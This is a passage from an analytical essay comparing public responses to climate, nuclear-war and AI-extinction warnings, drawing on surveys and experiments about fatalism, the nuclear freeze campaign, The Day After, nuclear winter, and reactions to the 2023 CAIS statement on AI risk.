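Fatalists accept the danger but think nobody can stop it. They seem to be a sizeable minority. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their survey answers. It classed 11.1% as aware of the risk but fatalistic, 5.8% as dismissive of it, and 61.6% as engaged with it.

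Statements that sound fatalistic can express doubt about other people. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* (2026), one man wrote that "Humans are incapable of changing", which leaves little room for action. Other participants complained that people didn't seem to care, or that climate change deniers were blocking progress. Someone who thinks this might give up, or might join a campaign to change people's minds.

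Much of the concern about fatalism is about young people. In *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than half agreed that humanity was doomed. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* (2025) examined what people wrote about climate change in Spanish-language digital media, and classed 29% of the responses as catastrophic thinking or fatalism. Many came from young people, who often described themselves as powerless.

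Some of these young people were activists, so despair doesn't always mean withdrawal. Goldwert and colleagues cite earlier research in which psychological distress strongly influenced collective action, and other studies that point to hope or collective efficacy. Distress may push people into activism, but activism may also cause distress, because activists spend time reading about the problem and watching governments do too little. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects with a survey taken at a single time.

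### Deadlines

A deadline can make a distant danger feel urgent. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Headlines presented this as a deadline of twelve years to save the planet. That wording seems to imply that effort after 2030 would be useless, although the IPCC's figure describes only what the 1.5°C target requires.

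For one of the messages in the 63-country experiment, participants read that by 2030 it would be clear whether the world could still keep warming below 2°C, and were asked to write to themselves from that year. The message raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, but had little effect on sceptics. We can't attribute the increase to the date alone, because participants also read about the dangers and spent several minutes imagining their future lives.

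The experiment ended in 2023, so it can't show what happens when a deadline passes. If the world looks much the same in 2031, some people may decide that the scientists exaggerated and lose trust in the warning. Others may believe the scientists, conclude that it is now too late, and lose their sense of response efficacy. A campaigner who then announced a new deadline to encourage the second group might confirm the first group's suspicions.

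Forecasters risk more of their credibility when they give a high probability and a short deadline. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasts are equally likely to be right, one putting the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 70% and the other at 1%. If three years pass without one, Bayes' rule lowers her credence in the first forecast from 50% to 23%. If the first forecast had been 10%, her credence in it would fall only to 48%. High estimates with early dates may therefore win more attention now but leave forecasters less trusted later, even if the danger remains.

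### What differs for AI

People who worry about the climate can eat less beef this week. The effect is tiny, but they can see that they have done something. Hardly anything they buy or give up would have a similar effect on the risk of extinction from AI, so an AI campaign has to ask for political action from the start. It lacks an easy first step, but it may also avoid a distraction, since Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which treating climate change as a problem for individuals made people feel helpless and worry about free riders.

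Climate campaigners can also point to visible damage. The message that raised belief most in the 63-country experiment described recent disasters near the reader, such as the 2021 heat wave in North America. AI can cause visible harm too, but people have to accept a longer argument to connect that harm to extinction.

AI audiences probably also include more doubters. Average belief in climate change in the 63-country experiment was 85.7 out of 100, and the doom message reduced policy support only among people whose belief was below about 65. In the October 2025 survey of Americans, barely half thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Nobody can infer from a climate experiment that doom messages about AI would also reduce policy support among doubters, but if they did, the effect could reach a much larger part of the audience.

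The largest difference may be that climate policy can partly succeed. Warming of 2°C is better than warming of 3°C, so a campaigner can always tell a fatalist that some damage can still be avoided. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so partial success means lowering its probability. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million lives in expectation, but nobody could tell whose lives they were. Campaigners can report visible steps, such as a new law or a laboratory inspection, but experts will disagree about how much each step reduces the risk.

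## Nuclear war: the freeze campaign, The Day After and the nuclear winter dispute

The campaign against nuclear war drew millions of Americans into political action in the early 1980s, even though, like an AI campaign, it couldn't ask people to start with a small change in their private lives. Social scientists studied these activists at the time, mostly with surveys, so we know a fair amount about who acted but less about why.

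### One demand

By 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She had first suggested two goals, a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, but then dropped the second, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

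Forsberg's proposal asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It left existing arsenals alone, so neither side would fall behind. Voters didn't need an opinion on warhead counts or missile accuracy to answer the question on New Jersey's 1982 ballot, which asked about a "mutual United States–Soviet Union nuclear weapons 'freeze'", according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The proposal also attracted people who disagreed about much else. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) lists both radical pacifists and out-of-power arms control advocates among the freeze's supporters.

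The freeze first went to a vote in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts backed it. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally the United States had seen. Campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. About a third of the American electorate lived in places with a freeze vote. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, reports that some 18 million people voted and 60% of them were in favour.

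These numbers are impressive but small compared with support in polls, which averaged 72% in 1983 and would be about 120 million of roughly 170 million American adults. Fewer than one in ten of those supporters voted for a freeze, about one in fifty signed a petition, and fewer than one in a hundred marched in New York. Most supporters had no freeze vote where they lived, so the first figure understates how many would have voted for it. Voting for a freeze was also unusually easy, because someone already in a voting booth only had to mark one more line.

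### What the movement achieved

President Ronald Reagan's administration took the campaign seriously enough to send officials around the country to speak against it. Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped instigate it, but an FBI report found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 without negotiating a freeze.

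Wittner nevertheless credits the movement with changing Reagan's course. In April 1982, shortly after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. From 1985 he had a willing partner in the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and large reductions followed.

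The timing supports Wittner's claim about Reagan's rhetoric better than his claim about the reductions, which came after the movement had begun to shrink and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Wittner answers that the movement influenced Gorbachev too, since he often met its leaders and took some of their advice. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, observes that historians of Reagan mostly play down the political threat the movement posed, while former members of the movement dominate the writing of its history.

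Partial success may also have weakened the campaign. The Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the peace movement when he embraced disarmament, and that people stopped paying attention to the freeze itself. This resembles the worry that good news about emissions makes people relax about the climate.

### A film that 100 million people watched

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The New York march had taken place 17 months earlier, so the film can't have started the movement, but activists hoped it would win them new supporters. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how freeze groups organised viewing parties and a White House official warned that the film would leave people with "a sense of hopelessness". Physicians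 cleared their schedules for distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

The film didn't noticeably change opinions about policy. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports a national telephone survey of 510 people before the broadcast that evening and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze and views on how likely or severe a nuclear war would be didn't change. The one significant shift favoured Reagan, as the share who would not name either him or his likely opponent, Walter Mondale, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Samples of this size could miss a change of about five percentage points in support for a freeze. But the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites more than a dozen studies, with follow-ups from minutes to months later, none of which found an effect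 on policy preferences.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked more psychological questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought more about nuclear war, felt less able to help prevent it, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. Their feelings about nuclear war had also become more passive. Despite these apparent signs of helplessness, they were more likely to say they intended to take anti-nuclear action, especially if they had watched the film.

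Many of these changes appeared in people who hadn't watched The Day After, so Schofield and Pavelchak attribute part of them to the public controversy. They had no comparison group that had escaped the controversy, so they couldn't separate its effect from other events, such as that autumn's anti-nuclear protests. Their result for felt efficacy also conflicts with Fiske's earlier review, which found essentially no effect. The timing of the interviews could explain part of the conflict. Adams interviewed different people a few hours apart. Repeated interviews with the same people can detect smaller changes, but they leave more time for other news to affect the answers.

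People can feel less able to prevent a war and still be more inclined to try. Someone who thinks about the danger every day may feel more helpless but also find it harder to do nothing. People may also say they intend to act and then not do so. Fiske reports that people did call anti-nuclear groups after the film, but mostly to ask for information, and that it produced no flood of protest to the government. Overpeck describes more activity, with so many calls to the White House that its operators needed a day to count them. Both agree that few viewers panicked and that the film didn't produce a new mass movement.

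The effects of *The Day After* soon faded. In the studies Fiske reviewed, people worried for at least a couple of weeks and kept thinking about nuclear war for several weeks. Six months later, some high school students said the film had made them more interested in voting, but one said he and his friends had discussed it for a few days and then tired of it.

The film may have mattered most to Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed". He still went ahead with new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

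### Who became active

Most people told pollsters they supported a freeze but did nothing more. Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans imagined a nuclear war as total destruction and that about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. But most didn't write to officials, join a group, donate money or sign a petition.

In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared ordinary citizens with anti-nuclear activists and with survivalists, who prepare to live through a war. The table combines their findings with those of other studies in Fiske's review.

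| Group | Likelihood of nuclear war | Can citizens prevent it? | Can they survive it? | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most citizens | Fairly low in the next ten years | No | No | None |
| Anti-nuclear activists | Higher, in some studies | Yes | No | Letters, donations |
| Survivalists | Relatively high | No | Yes | Shelters, stores of food |

Activists and survivalists both took the danger seriously and believed they could do something about it, but they favored different remedies. A person who thinks war is inevitable but survivable has reason to dig a shelter but not to write to Congress. So perceiving a high risk and feeling generally able to cope aren't enough to make people act politically. They also have to believe that politics can prevent the harm.

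The activists worried more than other people but felt more in control of their lives. They blamed governments for the danger, yet thought citizens had a moral duty to prevent it. This sense of duty could explain why some people act even though one person's contribution is tiny. Activists also had more support from friends and family. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, far more than most people did.

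These comparisons can't show that confidence led people to act, because someone who joins a group, meets committed people and wins a local vote will probably become more confident. Confidence also affected who heard the warning. A doctoral thesis from the University of Connecticut, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*. A separate experiment in the thesis found that frightening messages increased activism among women and reduced it among men. If that result is sound, an average across both sexes could hide two opposite reactions.

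### Psychic numbing

Many activists thought that inactive people were hiding their terror from themselves. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, called this "psychic numbing". He argued that people shut off their feelings about nuclear war because it is too frightening to think about, and that the effort leaves them without the energy to act. A numbed person can therefore look calm to an interviewer.

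This explanation matters for campaigns because it implies that more frightening facts will make numb people more numb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) describes the "bombing run", activists' name for a popular talk about what a nuclear warhead would do to the listeners' town. An executive of Physicians for Social Responsibility, the group that had made the talk famous, decided the talk's time had passed when a listener interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The article recommends anger, love, hope and action in place of fear, but acknowledges that researchers had hardly tested fear appeals on people who were already terrified.

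The evidence for widespread numbing was thin. Therapists met patients with vivid nuclear fears, but people who choose a therapist known for peace activism aren't typical. Surveys found that most adults seldom worried about nuclear war, which is consistent with both numbing and ordinary indifference. If low worry counts as hidden terror and high worry as open terror, no survey answer could count against the theory. A fair test needs in-depth interviews with a representative sample, and Fiske noted that nobody had conducted them.

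Fiske preferred the simpler explanation that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, whatever the issue. Researchers and activists who are preoccupied with nuclear war may assume that everyone else is too, and so invent a reason for the public's silence. She added that inaction isn't irrational if people are right that their own efforts would change nothing. Her explanation seems to me incomplete only if "numbing" includes any deliberate avoidance, since the Connecticut thesis did find that denial affected people's intentions to act. Some people were probably avoiding the subject, but the data don't show that most were.

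Psychologists now also use the term for insensitivity to large numbers of deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, argues that this insensitivity increases support for nuclear strikes, because two million deaths don't feel twenty times as bad as 100,000. This kind of numbing doesn't require hidden terror. It might make a warning that AI could kill all eight billion people feel little worse than one that it could kill 800 million.

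### A dispute over the size of a catastrophe

Scientists agreed that a large nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people but disagreed about how it would affect the climate. In 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues estimated in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and cool the land to between −15°C and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons. They wrote that even 100 megatons, a small part of the world's arsenals, might cause severe cooling if used on cities. Other scientists, writing alongside them, said they couldn't rule out human extinction.

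Sagan took the result to the public through a media campaign. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell argues that Sagan and his team put publicity ahead of normal scientific review. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more detailed model, which included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. The predicted cooling was milder and shorter, and people began to call it "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider considered a global apocalypse very unlikely but still expected serious damage to the climate and agriculture. Critics of Sagan took the new results as a sign that politics had inflated the first estimate.

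The dispute over nuclear winter never ended. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, describes a 2007 paper that found a war between India and Pakistan would have severe effects, and a 2018 study from the Los Alamos laboratory that found such a war would probably not cause a global winter. Research from 2022 estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause five billion deaths from starvation.

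Support for the freeze was already about as high in 1982, before Sagan's campaign, as it was in 1983, so warnings of nuclear winter can't have created it. The warnings may have influenced leaders more. Ingram considers the evidence strong that they affected Reagan and Gorbachev when the two discussed disarmament. In 2023, 9.1% of Americans still said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from the 1980s debate, compared with 5.2% who had learned about it from recent academic studies.

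Ingram also tested the effect of the warning in an experiment with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and saw two graphics on the 2022 estimates, with a note that their scale was controversial. Everyone then read a fictional news story in which Russia used three nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Among Americans, 17.5% of those who had seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 21.1% of those who had not. In Britain the figures were 18.0% and 20.9%.

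Ingram reports these as relative falls of 16% and 13% and calls them statistically significant. On his counts, neither country's result reaches the usual 95% threshold alone, but the combined fall of 3.3 points does. So spending a minute on a disputed estimate probably reduced support for retaliation slightly. But the treatment also made people think about deaths from blast and radiation. Every group that saw the estimate also saw the note about controversy, so we can't tell whether the dispute weakened the effect.

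In a real debate, people would also hear replies. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans conflicting arguments about using nuclear weapons. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages. The argument that kept its effect was that American use of nuclear weapons might encourage others to use them against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

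Someone who accepted the mildest estimate of nuclear winter still had strong reason to oppose nuclear war, because the explosions alone would kill millions. Experts who give the lowest and highest estimates of AI extinction risk don't agree on a comparable minimum level of harm. If the lowest estimates are right, the catastrophe may be too unlikely to justify much sacrifice, so the political argument about AI depends more on the disputed number than the argument about nuclear war did.

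### Precedent, or something to ask for

People could picture a nuclear war because two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which advises against campaigning on AI extinction, uses this to explain why *The Day After* worked. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a warning about one cannot draw on personal experience.

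The surveys mostly didn't find the success that this argument is meant to explain. The film briefly drew attention to nuclear war but left policy preferences unchanged. A 1970 study of viewers of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the actual bombings, was a closer test of the argument and had a similar result. Fiske reports that the film increased anxiety but didn't change views on nuclear policy.

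The freeze movement was a clearer success, but memory alone can't explain its timing, because more Americans remembered the Second World War in 1970 than in 1982. Knowing about Hiroshima doesn't keep people thinking about the danger either. Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* reports two surveys of more than 1,500 Americans, most of whom didn't think about nuclear weapons risk. Defenders of the precedent argument could fairly reply that few respondents had lived through the war. Activists in the 1980s also had more concrete images of nuclear war than other people did, so being able to picture it may help move people to act.

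The rival explanation is that the freeze gave people something to ask for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued in 1986 that the freeze had attracted millions of new activists because it "offered credible hope". By 1985 many of them could no longer base their hope on it, and some became inactive again. Their memories of the war hadn't changed over the previous three years, but a freeze had become less likely. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) also emphasises how quickly hundreds of organisations took up Forsberg's proposal and put it on local ballots.

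But other things changed besides the demand. Reagan increased military spending, and one of his officials said people could survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels to go around". Three quarters of Americans polled in late 1981 expected a nuclear war within a few years, according to Overpeck. The vote in western Massachusetts came before Reagan took office, which suggests the demand had some appeal of its own, but the region may have been unusually sympathetic. With only one movement to study, nobody can say how far it would have spread under a less alarming president.

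AI campaigners can't create a precedent, but they can copy parts of the freeze campaign's demand. If the United States and China both agreed to stop developing more powerful AI, existing systems would stay in place, as existing weapons would have under the freeze. A voter could support such a halt without knowing how the systems work or settling on a value of p(doom). Polls from 1982 suggest that she might support it even if she doubted that the other side would comply. As many as eight in ten Americans backed a nuclear freeze, and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union couldn't be trusted to honour one.

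The comparison is weaker on the question of what to halt. A missile test is a definite event, but experts would dispute which AI systems count as more powerful, and AI researchers are split over whether development should slow down. A freeze on warheads would also have taken away nothing that most voters used, whereas many people hope better AI will cure diseases or make their work easier. A simple demand might therefore lose support once opponents described what people would have to give up.

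## The 2023 one-sentence warning of extinction from AI

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning about AI extinction. The single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks of that kind. It didn't recommend any policy, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had asked voters to support a specific one.

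According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the warning. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that Yann LeCun, who won the award with them and worked at Meta, didn't sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists signatories from other fields, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter.

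### A warning without a number

The statement gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the risk at 2% at the time, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, put it at more than 90%, according to a June 2023 report by Rethink Priorities, an American think tank. Even a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, several times as many as COVID-19 caused.

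The statement was just as vague about the remedy. Its signatories might disagree about whether to stop AI development or to keep building more powerful systems and test them better, as the companies whose chief executives signed it continued to do.

This vagueness suited the Center's purpose. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this. A young researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, even if half of them secretly worry too. Once they have all seen Hinton's name on a public list, she can raise the subject with less risk to her reputation.

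The statement gave ordinary readers less to act on. In terms of Witte's model of fear appeals, it described a severe threat but no remedy. Voters alarmed by it had no ballot question to support and no bill to call their senators about.

Critics replied that extinction was speculation, and that talking about it distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some suspected self-interest, and the Los Angeles Times raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). This suspicion is more plausible for the executives than for university professors with nothing to sell.

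Researchers later tested the claim about distraction in experiments. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, didn't accept that people had to choose. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for action on both extinction and immediate risks such as misinformation. However, the release's headline put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had only agreed to list the two dangers together, which doesn't imply that they are equally serious.

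### Most Americans agreed, but few worried

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults in an online poll. It adjusted the results to match the adult population in age, sex, education, party and several other characteristics. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, though a majority of them still supported the statement.

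The statement probably did little to create public support for action, because many Americans already favoured it. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll from April, the month before the statement, in which 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. An estimated 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

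Respondents to both polls also reported how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In April, 71% worried only a little or not at all, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no change. So daily worry hardly changed during the weeks when the statement made the news.

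Most Americans therefore supported the statement without being very concerned. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with it might still oppose specific measures, and that people who disagreed might support some.

### Why some people rejected it

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and had them briefly explain their answers. The table shows the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, as reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

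| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example, mostly paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that misuse AI are a greater danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
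| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people watch too many films |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | It couldn't kill everyone without one |

One answer could count towards several reasons. For example, 7.9% of those who disagreed wrote both that other problems mattered more and that AI wasn't a threat yet. The sample was small, and Rethink Priorities didn't adjust it to represent the country. About 11% of all 1,101 respondents objected that other priorities mattered more, and about 7% objected that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

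Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some thought AI deserved attention, but less than war, so they might well support a law on AI. Others named climate change, which the statement hadn't mentioned. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older respondents. A campaigner could avoid this objection by leaving out the comparison, but readers might then think the warning was about something milder, such as lost jobs.

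People who said AI was not yet a threat rarely explained why a future danger needed no attention now. Their argument works only if society notices the danger in time and can then deal with it quickly. One respondent recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that 39 years had passed. Old warnings can make new ones less credible, even when the new ones come from different people and rest on different evidence.

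None of these reasons amounts to helplessness. Two people came closest to it. One wrote that whatever AI becomes is "inevitable", and the other wanted resources moved from AI to climate change but added that this "won't happen". Most of the others were disbelieving or indifferent, and didn't see a danger large or close enough to feel helpless about.

But people who disagreed with the statement were the least likely to feel helpless. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent it can still agree that preventing it should be a global priority. Helpless people were therefore probably among the majority who agreed, and Rethink Priorities didn't formally analyse the majority's reasons. People may also not know, or not say, why they disagree. A person who finds the subject unbearable might write that the danger is decades away, and would then be counted as thinking AI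 isn't a threat yet.

### The public's own estimates

Respondents to the June poll also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of people said there was no chance at all.

As in the surveys of AI researchers, a minority with very high answers pulled up the mean. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 40, 60 and 98%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% and the mean is 26%. An AI company could truthfully report that the most common estimate is 1%, while a campaigner could report that the average person sees a risk of one in four.

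The median of 15% was higher than the 5% that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey that autumn. But when Elsey and Moss asked people in April to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid, and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, because someone who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction may give nuclear war a 30% chance.

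People are also less likely to mention AI when nobody suggests it. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% who named climate change. In a YouGov poll the year before, which did give a list, 17% chose AI. Perhaps people find extinction from AI plausible when they read about it but don't think of it otherwise. Some may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

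The time frame in the question also affects the answers. In the April 2023 poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. An earlier YouGov poll, which gave no time frame, found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely. The answer options also differed, so the time frame may not explain the whole gap.

### One in fifty or one in 30 million

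The Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people estimate the same risk in a different format. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same group, the Institute asked people to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

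The second estimate for AI, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times lower than the first, 2%. The first would mean 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A risk with 270 expected deaths would hardly be a global priority, so people who took the second answer literally would draw the opposite political conclusion from people who took the first that way, even though the same respondents gave both.

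Answers in either format may not reflect what people believe. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may treat 1% as the smallest answer above zero. Someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents may decide that extinction must be rarer still. The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its test can't show how much each affected the answers. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute describes a related problem, which is that people usually ignore very small probabilities altogether but exaggerate them when asked to think about them.

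The format may affect experts less. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the Institute's employees wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had well-considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter a great deal in a dispute between estimates of 1% and 20%.

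Answers in the middle of the scale are also ambiguous, because "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% bin, which someone with no opinion might also choose.

Some comparisons change little with the answer format. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Lay estimates can therefore be useful for ranking dangers, or for following a trend if pollsters keep the wording the same. They are poor evidence that the typical American believes the risk is 15%.

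Many people may have reported little worry because they had no settled estimate of the risk until the pollster asked for one. This is a simpler explanation than numbness or helplessness, which would be a natural explanation if they really believed there was a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone this century.

### What changed afterwards

Governments responded faster than the public did. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking carefully at the statement, and in November 2023 he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The statement may have helped put extinction on the agenda, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political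 subject, so nobody knows how much of this would have happened without it.

The public showed little sign of mobilising. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are an imperfect measure, since people who hear about a warning on the news may have no reason to look it up. But in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

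Trippenbach and colleagues argue for campaigns about other harms, so they have a reason to stress this failure. The Center's stated aim was also more modest than building a mass movement. It wanted to open up discussion and let experts know they weren't alone, which search figures don't measure. The lack of public pressure still mattered because elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues voters rank low, as Trippenbach and colleagues note. A new president could drop the executive order without many voters punishing him.

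In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, up from 44% in YouGov's spring 2023 poll, though the two polls may have worded the question differently.

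## Experiments that show people the case for AI extinction risk

Comparing two polls can't show what changed people's minds, because people heard plenty of other things about AI in between. Researchers can learn more by presenting the case for extinction risk and questioning people straight afterwards. Participants usually rate the danger higher, but it is much less clear whether they then do anything about it, because hardly any studies have checked.

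### How far a warning moves people

In one of the earlier tests, Alexia Georgiadis worked with the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers. She showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. According to *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

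Georgiadis also asked people to name three events that could cause extinction. At first, more than 90% left out AI. After seeing a warning, between 26% and 64% of people, depending on which warning they saw, either ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. But someone who has just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI when listing events, so this measure reflects memory as well as belief. Everyone in the study saw a warning, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed if people had answered the same questions twice without seeing one.

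A reader of the summary objected to counting it as a success when more people have a new nightmare. The person who replied for the Observatory said people have a right to know. This person had learned of the risk at a talk and sometimes found it stressful. They never regretted learning of it because it led them to meaningful work on the problem, a career that few readers of a news article can take up.

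In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short lead text, and a control group saw none. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, they raised it by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

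People answering the capability question estimated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this wording mixes several judgements. A reader might accept that AI could kill everyone and still think it almost certainly won't, and only the second belief is an estimate of extinction risk.

Shorter messages seem to do little. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a single sentence, which included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Content may matter as well as length. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories of harm from AI worried people more when they described individual victims than when they gave statistics. Writers warning about extinction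 have no actual victims to describe yet.

### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

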